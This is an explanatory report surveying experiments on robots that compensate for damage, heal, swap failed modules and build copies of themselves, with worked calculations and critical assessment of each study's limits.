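A robot that compensates for damage uses up its redundancy, the spare legs, joints or strength it has beyond what its task requires. The robot in Cully and colleagues' experiments lost about a third of its top speed with one leg missing and nearly half with two missing. A four-legged robot has less to spare. It can walk on three legs, but *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) describes one that has to drag its body when both hind legs fail.

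The robot in the earlier cannibalisation example has 20 modules that each last 2,000 hours on average. It stops at the first failure, after about 100 hours. If its software could compensate for any one failure, the robot would stop at the second, after 100 + 2,000/19, or about 205 hours. Each further failure it could tolerate would add slightly more than 100 hours. In the earlier example, swapping modules across a large fleet raised the mean life to 2,000 hours.

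Even the doubling is probably too optimistic for a real robot, because the remaining joints carry more load. Zhong and colleagues warn that holding a tilted posture for long periods can overheat motors or wear out joints, and a limping robot may have to hold one.

Compensation alone would therefore do little to keep robots working for long if people refused to repair them. It could matter more if people tried to disable a robot by damaging it. These controllers respond to a motor that has lost power whatever the cause, so disabling one motor might not stop the robot, though cutting power to the whole robot would.

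### Soft bodies, cuts and glue

Soft robots tend to fail more gradually. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a wrist from six plastic lattice tubes that lengthen or shorten when motors twist them. If one strut in the lattice breaks, the others still carry some load. The researchers melted part of one tube, cut another with scissors, and collected 60 seconds of new data. A laptop then needed 4.5 seconds to update the model that estimates forces from the wrist's shape.

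In the test, an ordinary robot arm slid the wrist along a curved surface, guided only by those estimates. The wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path before the damage and for an average of 85% over three trials after adaptation. Without adaptation, the arm failed before reaching the end. But the wrist acted only as a sensor, so the test doesn't show that it could still push or lift as before. The update also relied on reference measurements from a separate force sensor and a motion-tracking system, which a robot outside a laboratory may not have.

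Avtges and colleagues also cut five tubes and glued them back together by hand. Cutting reduced their stiffness by 9–18%. After gluing, three were stiffer than when new and two were softer, by 6–12%. A robot with a mended part may therefore have to adapt again. Likewise, after the makeshift leg repair in the Paris experiments, the standard gait reached only half its usual speed, while a newly learned one came close to the robot's best.

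### Materials that heal

Self-healing materials contain their own glue. The simplest kind contains tiny capsules of liquid resin. When a crack breaks the capsules, the resin flows into the gap and hardens. This usually works only once in the same spot, because the capsules there are then empty.

Other polymers use reversible chemical bonds to hold their long molecules together. These bonds break under stress and can form again when the cut surfaces touch, often with some heat. The same place can heal many times, as long as something brings the two sides back together.

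Metals can heal by flowing. Some alloys are liquid at room temperature, and engineers seal them in rubber to make stretchable wiring. If a cut breaks the circuit, the liquid can flow back together and reconnect it. Alloys that melt at slightly higher temperatures, like those in VSL-Skin's struts, can also bear loads because they stay solid in normal use and melt only for repair.

*How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) describes a robot tendon that uses an alloy that melts at 47 °C, about the temperature of hot tap water. Melting alone gives a weak joint, because an oxide film forms on the broken surfaces and keeps the metal from fusing properly. The researchers therefore had the robot use its own motor to slosh the molten metal around, which broke up the film.

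They tested the tendon on a life-sized robot leg. A landing broke the healing module, and after the healing sequence the leg did 13 squats without another break. In a bench test, the healed module held more than "tens of kilograms", but this is hard to judge without knowing how much an unbroken module can hold. Thirteen squats are also a very short test for a leg that would take thousands of steps a day. Still, the experiment shows that healing can work in a part that carries a robot's weight, as well as in its skin.

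Dam also describes a soft gripper made of material that can recover from visible damage. The gripper is filled with loose particles that lock together around an object. Soft parts need self-healing more than other parts. Avtges and colleagues note that soft actuators often last only hours or even minutes in continuous use, while ordinary electric motors can last hundreds of times longer or more. Self-healing may therefore only help soft actuators last as long as ordinary motors already do.

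Healing closes gaps, but it does not replace material that has worn away or restore a precise shape. A gear with worn teeth has lost metal, and melting the remaining metal would ruin the teeth that still fit. A burnt-out motor has charred insulation between its windings, and a chip depends on patterns far too fine for a flowing metal to restore. The forearm was the part that failed most often on Figure's humanoids at BMW. Healing conductors might one day help with its moving cables, but not with its circuit board or the wrist motors.

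## Experiments on robots that replace parts

When a motor burns out or a circuit board fails, something has to replace it. This is easiest in a robot made of modules, because the repairer only has to separate and join them. The best-known recent example is the Truss Link, a bar-shaped module from Columbia University. The replacement of a "dead" Truss Link made headlines in 2025.

### Growing a robot from loose bars

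A Truss Link is a robotic bar that weighs 280 grams. Two motors push its ends outwards and can lengthen it from 28 to 43 cm. Each end holds a small spherical magnet that turns freely, so two bars can attract each other from almost any angle. To let go, a bar pulls the end all the way in, drawing the magnet back inside its shell. Each bar has its own batteries and Wi-Fi connection, but no camera or motion sensor.

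In the main experiment, which Wyder and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in July 2025, six loose bars started on a carpeted course 3.9 metres long. They grew into a larger robot in four steps:

1. Three bars joined to form a three-pointed star, and the other three formed a triangle.
2. The star and the triangle joined to form a flat diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a bar along each of its six edges.
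4. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar from a slope and used it as a walking stick.

The robot gained new ways to move as it grew. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards, while the triangle and the star can steer, and the tetrahedron can topple itself onto obstacles.

Wyder and colleagues also report that the walking stick made the tetrahedron over 66.5% faster down a 10° slope. With the stick, the tetrahedron covered less distance per step, but each step took less time. The gain is hard to see in their table of speeds because the table lists distance per step.

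| Robot | Distance per step (body lengths) | Time per step | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 0.267 | 36 s | 10.9 cm/min |
| Tetrahedron with walking stick | 0.198 | 16 s | 18.2 cm/min |

The speeds use the paper's body length of 24.5 cm. With the stick, the robot covers 26% less ground per step but steps 2.25 times as often, so it moves about 1.665 times as fast (0.74 × 2.25).

The walking stick also made the robot erratic. The distance per step had a standard deviation of about three-quarters of its average, because the robot tended to turn away from the downhill direction. The measurements left out periods when a robot was stuck. Larger robots weren't always faster, as the triangle moved 1.4 cm per step, compared with 5.8 cm for a single bar.

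### What the operator contributed

An operator steered every physical run. To find out which shapes would form without one, Wyder and colleagues simulated the course 2,000 times, for 20 minutes each, and sent the bars random commands. The diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of the runs and the tetrahedron in none.

They argue that more runs would eventually have produced a tetrahedron, since the physical robot managed it, and that Truss Links could therefore "grow" even if they moved at random. But that might take impractically long. With no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance per run is probably no higher than about 0.15%. Even at 0.15%, a tetrahedron would form about once in 220 hours of random movement, and a Truss Link's battery lasts 40 minutes, according to *Exploring Environment Exploitation for Self-Reconfiguration in Modular Robotics* (Wyder, Bae and colleagues, 2025).

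This follow-up paper reports 43 attempts in total to fold the first tetrahedron. It also describes the courses as contrived, with ledges and slopes built to make particular movements possible. People had therefore both steered the robots and built terrain that helped them move.

### Swapping the dead bar

The repair experiment began with a tetrahedron that already had a walking stick. The robot attached itself to a fresh bar, and after 36 seconds the walking stick received a signal to act as if it had died. Truss Links are programmed to contract completely when the battery runs low, which releases both magnets, so the robot can shed the bar while the bar still has some power. The old stick dropped off and rolled down the slope. The robot toppled over twice to get into position, lifted the fresh bar and was walking with it about six minutes after the start.

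The robot did replace a part, but under favourable conditions. It needed the slope to pick up the new bar, and the slope also carried the old one out of the way. The bar that "died" was the walking stick, which the tetrahedron can move without, not one of the six edges that hold it up. The bar also let go under its own power. If its motor had jammed, it couldn't have retracted its magnets, and the robot would have had to pull it off. Wyder and colleagues describe one successful swap and do not say how many times they tried.

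The researchers also tested whether robots could reassemble themselves after a fall. They let three flat shapes crawl off a 30 cm ledge, which broke some of the magnetic connections but not the bars. The operator got each shape back together at least once, but several other attempts failed, some because bars rolled away.

In the last experiment, one robot helped to assemble another. A tetrahedral robot stood on a platform and lowered its walking stick through a slot to lift the middle of a flat arrangement of six bars. The loose ends below could then join to form a second tetrahedron. Six bars weigh about 1.7 kg, but a magnetic connection can hold only about 1.4 kg (13.7 newtons), so the helper had to brace its stick against the edge of the slot. The researchers tried various arrangements over 61 trials, and after the final change to the set-up, 3 of 10 attempts worked. The common causes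 of failure were operator errors, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections. Better control software might prevent the operator errors, but not the other two problems.

### Strong joints and easy joints

A connection that detaches easily for repair may also detach while the robot is working. In their follow-up paper, Wyder and colleagues compare the Truss Link with a larger module, the Variable Topology Truss, which weighs 2.8 kg and locks onto its neighbours with a mechanical latch. The latch makes a stronger structure, but the two halves have to line up carefully. In one test, a triangle of these modules took nearly five minutes to crawl up to another and lock on.

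Engineers at Northwestern University prioritised strong joints in their modular robots. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) describes robots made of modules that can each move independently. A module is a ball with a stick on either side, and the ball contains a motor, a battery and a small computer. Alone, it can roll at 0.46 metres per second or jump 37 cm high. Up to five modules form a "metamachine" that can walk across sand, mud and tree roots. The joints withstand a pull of 3,500 newtons, about 250 times as much as a Truss Link's, but a person must tighten six screws on each one.

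For the damage tests, Yu and colleagues used a four-legged robot with a fifth module as its spine. They trained separate controllers in simulation for the intact robot and for three kinds of damage, then trained a single controller to imitate all of them. This controller receives no information about which modules are missing, and adapts to how the body responds to its commands. On the real robot, the researchers removed one hind leg, then both, and finally everything except one module. In all three cases the robot travelled further than with its original controller.

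The experiments tested whether the robots could compensate for damage, like the walking robots in the previous section, and the robots did not replace any parts. The 2025 preprint says that they cannot yet take in modules or rearrange themselves to repair damage. However, when the study appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026, Electronics360's *Self-sufficient modular robots flip, jump and function even when split apart* (2026) reported that the robots reconfigure themselves when broken and that a severed leg can keep rolling until it rejoins the others. A severed module can roll back, at least on concrete or brick, but a person has to reattach it with a screwdriver, and it couldn't roll across grass.

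The robot can keep working after losing most of its body, but its controller ran on a separate computer that sent commands over Wi-Fi. Switching off that computer would stop the robot. Yu and colleagues say that the controller could in principle run on a module instead.

### Keeping a dead module working

A robot may not need to replace a dead module if the neighbouring modules can supply what it lacks. EPFL's *Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience* describes the Swiss university's 2026 experiment with Mori3, a robot made of four triangular modules that fold along their edges. The researchers cut off the central module's battery power, wireless communication and sensing. Its neighbours passed it electricity and data, and the robot walked up to a barrier and squeezed underneath. Without that help, the dead module would have prevented the other three from moving properly.

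The research team found that sharing one or two of the three resources was not enough to make larger robots more reliable. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose every module has its own battery, radio and sensor, each of which fails with probability 0.1, and the robot needs all its modules to work. If modules can share a resource, assume that one working source is enough for the whole robot. With n modules, the chance that the robot works is:

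- 0.9³ⁿ if the modules share nothing
- (1 − 0.1ⁿ)² × 0.9ⁿ if they share two of the three resources
- (1 − 0.1ⁿ)³ if they share all three

| Modules | Share nothing | Share two resources | Share all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 66% | 99.97% |
| 8 | 8% | 43% | Almost 100% |

(The numbers are an illustration, not EPFL's.) If the modules share all but one resource, a larger robot is still less reliable, because each new module adds something that can fail.

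The same reasoning applies to motors, which the modules did not share. A neighbouring module can power a motor whose battery has died, but it can't make a burnt-out motor turn. If each module's motor also failed with probability 0.1, adding modules would again make the robot less reliable. Sharing can therefore postpone some replacements, but not those of worn mechanical parts. Sharing would also keep the robot running if someone tried to stop it by disabling a single module's battery.

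### Rearranging the modules that still work

In self-reconfiguration, a modular robot rearranges its own modules. A robot without spares can replace a dead module with a healthy one from a less important position, or close the gap the dead one left. It still has fewer working modules than before the failure, but it may regain the ability it needs most.

Several small drones can join to fly as a single aircraft, and if one fails, its dead weight may make the aircraft uncontrollable. In *TransforMARS*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) developed software that plans how to move the failed drone to a safer position. Healthy drones must carry it there, and there must be enough of them to keep that part of the aircraft under control. The software first moves other drones out of the way, then reassembles the rest in an order that leaves a clear path for each one.

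In simulation, this worked when two of six drones had failed, and for irregular shapes such as a heart made of 11 drones. In the physical test, nine small drones flew the planned paths but never attached to one another. Huang and colleagues explain that existing mechanisms for docking and separating become noticeably unstable after a single use, while a full rearrangement requires drones to dock and separate many times in a row. They write that no one had yet reported this kind of aircraft successfully reconfiguring itself in the real world.

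Repair crews are even harder to send to spacecraft. *Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft* (Sikka, Shen and Mou, 2026) simulates a repair method based on how wounds heal. A module that loses contact with a neighbour sends out a distress signal. Other modules pass on the signal and the direction of the damage, and move towards the gap if they can do so without disconnecting their neighbours. Once the gap has closed, they try to retrace their movements to restore the original shape. The table shows how often all the surviving modules in a tree-like structure ended up connected.

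| Modules at the start | 10% fail | 20% fail | 30% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 71% | 45% |
| 80 | 56% | 30% | 6% |
| 160 | 37% | 10% | 1% |

These rates understate how well the method works, because a single disconnected module counts as a failure, and that is more likely in a large structure. When 30% of 160 modules failed, 93% of the rest still ended up in one connected body. But the simulated modules could pivot around one another and reattach without the docking problems that the real drones had.

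Modules could also help with diagnosis. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025) built almost 200 electronic cubes that exchange messages only with the cubes they touch. People stacked them into a plane, a guitar, a boat and a table. In three runs per shape, every cube identified the kind of object it was part of after about three minutes.

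The researchers trained another version to detect missing neighbours, and on simulated shapes it identified the direction of the damage more than 90% of the time. In simulation, it could also direct the regrowth of whole objects from a few cubes, with an accuracy of 64% for houses and 95% for boats. The physical cubes can't move, however, and they need external power. Moreno and colleagues say that self-repair would require adding a way for them to move.

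### Screws, rust and missing parts

Most machines are not made of modules that snap together. The University of Tokyo robot that tightened its own screws was a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels. In that 2019 experiment, software used a computer-aided design (CAD) model of the robot to calculate where each screw was and how an arm could reach it with a screwdriver, but it did not decide which screws to tighten. The experiment was an early demonstration that a robot could maintain an ordinary bolted body, although the robot did not remove or replace any parts.

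A CAD model may not match a machine's condition after years of use. *From CAD to POMDP* (Baumgärtner, Hansjosten and colleagues, 2025) describes the German disassembly robot mentioned earlier, which was developed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology to cope with such differences. A POMDP, or "partially observable Markov decision process", is a mathematical description of a problem in which each action changes the situation but the decision-maker can't see the situation fully. For example, the robot may be unable to see whether rust has seized a screw.

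For each pair of parts, the software stores the probability ψ that one can move away from the other in a given direction. The CAD model provides the starting values, 1 for free and 0 for blocked. If an inspection suggests that two parts may be stuck together, the value might drop to 0.5. The chance of removing part i is then

P = p × max over directions of (ψᵢ₁ × ψᵢ₂ × … × ψᵢₙ)

where p is the chance that the tool carries out its movement correctly. If a cover touches two other parts, with values of 1 and 0.5 in the best direction, and p is 0.9, the robot has a 45% chance of removing it. After each attempt, the software updates its estimates according to what happened.

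Baumgärtner and colleagues give the example of an electric motor with two lids, either of which gives access to the rotor inside. An ordinary planner would always choose the larger lid because it has fewer screws. Suppose it takes 60 seconds to remove that lid and 100 seconds to remove the smaller one. (These times are invented.) If the larger lid's screws are stuck, the robot wastes 20 seconds finding out and then has to remove the smaller lid, which makes 120 seconds in total. If q is the probability that the screws are stuck, starting with the larger lid takes an average of

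60(1 − q) + 120q = 60 + 60q seconds

This is less than 100 seconds as long as q is below two-thirds. Above that, the robot should start with the smaller lid.

The robot can also mill through a part that won't come off. To discourage it from cutting through everything, the software scores each action by the time it takes plus a penalty for destroying valuable parts. eWeek reports that in one physical demonstration, the researchers deliberately jammed a screw in an electric motor, and the robot stopped trying to unscrew it and milled off the lid. In another, the robot detected that a screw was missing from an angle grinder and skipped the unscrewing step.

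The robot removed the target part in all 30 handling trials. It succeeded with screws 60% of the time at first, then in all 30 trials after the researchers had it search for the screw head.

These are strong results for disassembly, but a repair also requires a new part and reassembly. The robot was built for recovering parts and recycling, where a ruined lid may not matter. In a repair, the machine would need a new lid as well as a replacement for the part that failed. Milling lets a robot get past stuck fasteners, but it could make a fleet more dependent on its spare-parts suppliers.

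### Why the whole job is harder than the swap

In the Truss Link and Mori3 experiments, the researchers caused the fault and knew where it was, but a repair robot would have to find the fault. If a humanoid's wrist stops moving, the cause could be the motor, a gear, a cable or the circuit board. Replacing the whole forearm avoids the need to find the cause, but it uses up three good parts to fix one bad one unless something can later repair the old forearm. Better diagnosis makes a store of spares last longer. The Karlsruhe system doesn't locate the fault, because it starts with a target part and an initial inspection that estimates which parts are stuck.

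The robot also has to reach the fault. The Karlsruhe software first checks whether the tool can get to a part, then whether the arm can, and only then calculates the full movement, which takes much more computing. A second robot can work on an elbow that the first can't reach, but the screw it needs may be behind a bundle of cables that it has to move and later put back.

Even a small error rate adds up over a long job. Suppose a cover has eight screws and the robot gets one try at each. At a success rate of 60% per screw, it would remove all eight less than 2% of the time. The result of 30 successes out of 30 is much better, but that is too few trials to rule out a true rate as low as about 90%, at which the robot would remove all eight only about 45% of the time. Retries would improve these odds, unless a failed attempt had damaged the screw head. The robot would also have to put the screws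 back.

Finally, something has to test the repair. The Truss Link robot walked away with its new bar, which showed that the connection held for the moment, but Wyder and colleagues noticed that connectors and motor shafts sometimes came loose after repeated use. A new motor in a humanoid could likewise pass a short test and fail hours later because a plug was not fully in or a bolt was too loose. A proper test has to run the motor under a realistic load for long enough to expose such mistakes. A recycling robot can skip this step because the products it takes apart don't have to work again.

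The two robot arms in *ALOHA Unleashed*, described earlier, came closer to a complete autonomous repair when they fitted a new finger to another robot, though the finger slid into a slot and needed no screws. Only the first row of the table below describes a robot using a spare to replace a part treated as failed. Dashes mark demonstrations without a success rate.

| System | Who or what steered it | What was replaced | Trials | Success rate |
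|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truss Link, dead bar | Person at a keyboard | One bar, used as a walking stick | One success described | – |
| Truss Link, first tetrahedron | Person at a keyboard | Nothing (assembly) | 43, including set-up changes | First success on attempt 43 |
| Truss Link, robot-assisted assembly | Person at a keyboard | Nothing (assembly) | 10 after the last set-up change | 30% |
| Truss Link, simulation | Random commands | Nothing (assembly) | 2,000 | 0% for the tetrahedron |
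| Legged metamachine | Learned controller on a separate computer | Nothing (kept moving after losing modules) | 3 kinds of physical damage | Beat the original controller in all 3 |
| Mori3 | Not stated by EPFL | Nothing (neighbours supplied power and data) | Demonstration | – |
| Flying modules | Planning software | Nothing (flew the paths without docking) | Demonstration with 9 drones | – |
| Modular spacecraft, simulation | Software in each module | Nothing (survivors closed gaps) | Repeated random trials | 37% fully reconnected (160 tree-like modules, 10% failed) |
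| Electronic bricks | Software in each brick, no movement | Nothing (recognised their shape) | 12 | 100% |
| PR2 | Software using a CAD model | Nothing (tightened its own screws) | Demonstration | – |
| Karlsruhe robot, part removal | Planning software | Nothing (removed parts) | 30 | 100% |
| Karlsruhe robot, screw removal | Planning software | Nothing (removed screws) | 30 with the search step | 100%, compared with 60% without the search |

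## Experiments on machines that build copies of themselves

In the Truss Link work, one robot helped six loose bars form a second robot of the same shape. Other machines have done most of the assembly of a copy, and 3D printers have made many of their own parts. In every case, people supplied the starting materials, such as finished modules, living cells or spools of plastic. The less people supply, the better the evidence that robots could one day multiply without human help.

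### Cubes on a powered table

In 2005, Hod Lipson's laboratory, then at Cornell University, built a robot from a stack of four identical cubes, each about 10 cm on a side. A diagonal cut divides every cube into two halves, and a motor swivels one half against the other, which lets the stack bend. Electromagnets on the faces attach and release other cubes. Cornell's own account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), explains how the robot copied itself:

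1. The stack bent over and set its top cube on the table.
2. It bent to one side, picked up a new cube from a "feeding station" and added it to the first.
3. It repeated this, but one stack can't reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished copy helped by standing itself up.

The whole process took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. The 2017 survey mentioned earlier calls this kind of copying "self-assisted reproduction".

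In *Self-reproducing machines*, Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005) describe the cubes as autonomous, and each one held the complete program for copying. But the researchers made the job easier by putting the new cubes at fixed stations, so the robot never had to search for one. The cubes also drew power through contacts in the table, so the robot and its copy couldn't work anywhere else.

Lipson argued that self-replication is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings. Rabbits, for example, replicate well in a forest, poorly in a desert and not at all in deep space. By that standard, the cubes replicated well in one environment, a table in Ithaca, New York.

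They also score low on Chirikjian's degree of self-replication, because a robot made of four identical cubes is only about four times as complex as one cube. One way to raise the score is to start from simpler parts. Lee and Chirikjian tested this in *Robotic self-replication* (2007) with a robot that collected six subsystems from a partly structured environment and assembled them into a working replica of itself. They measured how simple the parts were by counting the active elements in each subsystem and the connections between subsystems. They took the result as a hint that fully autonomous machines could one day copy themselves from many very basic components, though assembling six subsystems is still far from that.

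### A seal that buds

Lipson moved to Columbia, where he worked on the robot that copied itself in *Robotic Budding*, released by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026. Their module has two triangular segments linked by two motorised joints, so it can lie flat or fold up. Each end carries five magnets and can attach to either end of any other module. They used this one design to make two bodies, a three-module "trilobite" and a five-module "seal" with rear flippers.

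To copy the seal, the researchers scattered five spare modules around it. An operator watched from nearby and steered the seal with commands to step forward, turn left and turn right. The pull between the magnets falls with the fourth power of distance, so it becomes 16 times as strong when the gap halves. The operator therefore only had to bring the seal close to a module for the two to snap together. After five pick-ups, the seal was part of a ten-module body. The new half, still flat, then folded into a second seal. The operator triggered a programmed sequence in which the two seals moved against each other until the magnets between them separated. The trilobite copied itself in the same way from three spare modules.

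Zhang and colleagues also calculate how cleanly the old and new modules separate. For a robot with n modules, their index is

σ = (original modules left in the parent + new modules in the copy) ÷ 2n

For the seal, σ is (5 + 5) ÷ 10 = 1, because the parent kept all its own modules. The cube robot began by giving away its top cube. If it later replaced that cube with a new one, its σ would be (3 + 3) ÷ 8 = 0.75. The difference matters if the copying fails halfway, because the seal would still be complete but the cube robot would be missing a cube.

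The seal worked in a harder environment than the cubes but had more help. It carried its own batteries and gathered scattered modules, but a person always decided where it went. The person also judged by eye whether a module had attached, because the modules have no way to measure this.

The evidence is one success for each body. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many attempts failed, which makes it impossible to estimate a success rate. The new seal made a few turns on command, showing that it could move independently. Nobody has tested whether it can collect five more modules and build a third seal. It probably could, since it has the same hardware as its parent, but it would need an operator and another delivery of finished modules.

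Another advantage of ready-made modules is that the accuracy of each copy depends on the factory that made them rather than on the parent. A seal with worn joints can still produce a copy with new ones, as long as it can walk well enough to collect them.

### Robots that build with blocks

Researchers at MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms want small robots to assemble large structures from lightweight lattice blocks, which they call voxels. Each robot moves like an inchworm, gripping the structure with one end while it swings the other forward. One small robot takes far too long to build anything big, so the researchers want the robots to copy themselves.

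*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much copying would reduce building time. Suppose a robot has to build a cube with sides L blocks long. It needs L³ blocks, and the average trip to deliver one grows in proportion to L, so the building time grows as L⁴. If the robot first makes enough copies to have L robots, the time grows only as L³. If some of the robots are also larger and carry bigger blocks, it grows as L². Doubling the cube's side would therefore multiply the building time by 16 for one small robot, by 8 for a growing team of small robots, and by 4 for a team of mixed sizes.

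The software for MIT's assembler robots decides whether a robot should work on the structure, build another robot or build a bigger one. The robots only follow instructions from a central computer. In 2022 they copied themselves only in simulation, because the magnets that held their modules together were too weak. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, said in the MIT News article *Flocks of assembler robots show potential for making larger structures* that the team was "almost — but not quite" able to have one robot make another that walked away.

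In the 2024 conference paper *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld replaced the magnetic joints with solder that melts at a low temperature. In that version, one physical robot did assemble another, stacking modules that a person fed it one at a time. Small heaters melted the solder at each joint, which took about six minutes to flow and cool, so the seven joints in an eight-module robot would take about 42 minutes. Towards the end, the first robot could no longer reach the top of the stack, and the new robot helped by bending into more convenient positions, as the cubes did in 2005.

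The new robot then helped its builder extend a small beam that could hold a robot's weight, but it did not build a third robot. Extending the beam is a better test of a copy than a few turns on the spot, because it is useful work of the kind the robot was designed for.

The robot was unreliable even at walking. In a test on a row of blocks, 7.1% of its steps failed, mainly because it couldn't detect that a step had gone wrong. At that rate, it would have a 48% chance of taking ten steps without a failure. A simple contact switch might fix much of the problem.

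In 2025 the group concentrated on building faster. In *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly*, Smith, Kyaw and colleagues (2025) had two new robots assemble a small bench from 3D-printed blocks, and two people sat on it. Each block combined up to 16 voxels, and a robot could place about one block a minute, building nearly 13 times as fast as the 2024 system. The robots could be fairly crude because the blocks slide into place even when dropped about 3 cm off target. The precision comes from the printers that made the blocks, just as the seal's precision came from a factory.

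| Work | Built in hardware | Only simulated or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Abdel-Rahman and colleagues, 2022 | A robot that could walk and place parts | Robots building copies and larger robots; a mixed team building a cone |
| Smith and colleagues, 2024 | A robot that assembled a second one; a small beam built by both | Larger robots carrying eight or nine voxels at once |
| Smith and colleagues, 2025 | Two robots that built a bench | Larger teams building cubes of up to 4,096 voxels; robots assembling more robots |

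The newer robots have solder plates between their modules so that one robot could eventually assemble another, but the 2025 experiments didn't test this. People also fed the robots blocks by hand. A conveyor belt could do that job, so this is a less serious limitation than relying on an operator to steer the seal.

### Frog cells in a dish

The experiment with the most generations used living cells rather than motors. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) worked with xenobots, which are small clusters of cells from the African clawed frog. As xenobots move around a dish of loose frog cells, they push some of the cells into piles. Cells in a large enough pile stick together and develop into a new moving cluster, which can make piles of its own.

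The shape of the first clusters made a large difference to how long they kept reproducing. An AI program searched for a shape that would prolong the process and found one like a C. Douglas Blackiston then built clusters in that shape, which produced four generations of descendants, according to the Wyss Institute's *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*.

Here the copies made further copies, which the seal and the MIT robots have not yet shown. But the parents do very little of the construction, because each loose cell already contains everything it needs to live, attach itself to its neighbours and develop, including its own food. *Biological Robots*, a review of the field, notes that xenobots survive in fresh water without being fed, whereas robots made from mammalian cells would need a carefully controlled supply of nutrients.

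Motors and chips can't assemble themselves, so something has to turn each part the right way round, fasten it, connect its wires and load its software. Even Truss Links, which have magnets to help them join, never formed a pyramid when they moved at random in simulation. Xenobots gather loose cells but don't make any, so they stop copying themselves when researchers stop adding cells to the dish.

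### Printers that print printers

The robots described so far assembled parts without making them. RepRap, an open-source project that began at the University of Bath, developed a 3D printer that makes parts for copies of itself, which a person then puts together. The printer melts plastic and lays it down in thin layers. Its designers wanted it to print as many of its own parts as possible.

In 2008, a RepRap 3D printer made a complete set of its own plastic parts. The Engineer's *Machine copies itself* reported that team member Vik Olliver assembled them into a new printer in New Zealand. The new printer soon made a drive-belt tensioner for another printer. Sells's doctoral thesis on the RepRap's design, *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine*, treats this as evidence of "replication without degeneracy".

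A printer with a slightly crooked frame may print slightly crooked parts, and a printer built from them could be worse. The cubes and the seal avoid this problem, called degeneracy, by using factory-made modules. One good part from one child machine is encouraging, but it can't rule out a slow decline over ten generations. People can also correct errors as they assemble and adjust each new printer, so the printer's own accuracy matters less.

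Akarinohon's *RepRap Project*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that the 2008 RepRap could print 48% of its own parts, not counting fasteners. The RepRap project's website gives 70%. These figures are hard to compare without knowing which version of the printer each describes and what the project counted.

Leaving fasteners out of the count can make a big difference. If the 2008 machine had as many nuts and bolts as other parts, counting them would halve the share of its parts that it could print, from 48% to 24%. The 48% and 70% figures also don't show which parts are missing, and these include the motors that move the print head and the electronics that control it. The website describes plans to print circuitry, which the project had already done experimentally, but not the chips.

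RepRap has nevertheless multiplied far more than any of the robots. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. If the number had grown steadily from a single printer, it would have doubled about every two and a half months. But people bought the missing parts, assembled each machine and decided to make another. The estimate therefore shows how quickly a partly self-copying machine can spread when thousands of people are willing to do the rest of the work, but not how quickly one could spread by itself.

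### Printing parts that move and conduct

Printing more of a robot means printing the parts that make it move, and gears are a good place to start because they can be made from one material. In the bench-building robots, Smith and colleagues combined a small purchased motor with printed gears that turn the output shaft once for every 144 turns of the motor. The complete joint weighs about 400 grams and produces roughly 10–15 newton metres of torque before it fails. Abdel-Rahman and colleagues put the upper limit for the commercial servo motors in their earlier system at around 10 newton metres of torque.

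By that comparison, printed gears can compete with bought ones for short bursts. But the figure for the printed joint is its breaking point, and a robot would have to run well below it. The figure also doesn't measure wear, and plastic teeth that survive building one bench might not last a year in a factory. The motor, its controller and the position sensors still come from suppliers.

Motors are harder to print than gears. An ordinary electric motor needs magnetic material, good conductors and thin insulation between the conductors, packed closely together with a small gap around the moving part. Printers have produced some simpler devices that combine a few of these functions.

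*A Monolithic Force-Proprioception Soft Acutuator Enabled by Single-Material 3D printing* (2026) describes a soft actuator with a built-in sensor, both printed from the same flexible, conductive plastic on a commercial printer. A person then only has to remove the supporting material and attach wires to the sensor. Thin layers and slow cooling help make the actuator airtight, but taking either too far can ruin the sensor. If the layers are too thin, the nozzle drags the weak sensor along with it, and if cooling is too slow, the plastic doesn't set in time.

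An actuator like this could move a soft gripper, but it could not replace the motor in a humanoid's knee. It also has to be airtight, and the robot would need a way to supply it with air.

*Toward 3D Printable Non-Planar Electroadhesive Structures for Active Anchoring* (2026) reports that one printer made both the plastic body and the conductive electrodes of pads that grip surfaces using electric charge. It printed both in a single job, so the layers did not have to be aligned by hand. However, the researchers used bought Kapton tape, a heat-resistant film 0.12 mm thick, for the insulation on top. They did not systematically test how many times a pad could grip and release, or the voltage at which its insulation would break down.

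The tape is a part the robot would need but could not make. Motor windings also need thin, reliable insulation. The printed electrodes are 2 mm wide with 2 mm gaps between them, which is fine for a gripping pad, but the features on a modern chip are tens of thousands of times smaller. A robot with a printer like this could make new gripping pads if it had enough tape, but it could not make the computer that controls them.

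### From raw material to a second generation

None of these experiments started with raw material and ended with a working robot that could repeat the process. Even RepRap, which makes more of its own parts than the others, starts from plastic that a chemical plant produced and another factory drew into uniform filament.

Combining the existing systems would automate part of the copying. A robot could take blocks and gears from a printer and assemble them, so no one would have to carry parts between the two machines. But a motorised joint is much harder to assemble than a bench. The robot would have to line up gears, fit a motor, plug in a circuit board and tighten small screws, and then test the result. MIT's robots avoid nearly all of this by receiving each joint as a finished module.

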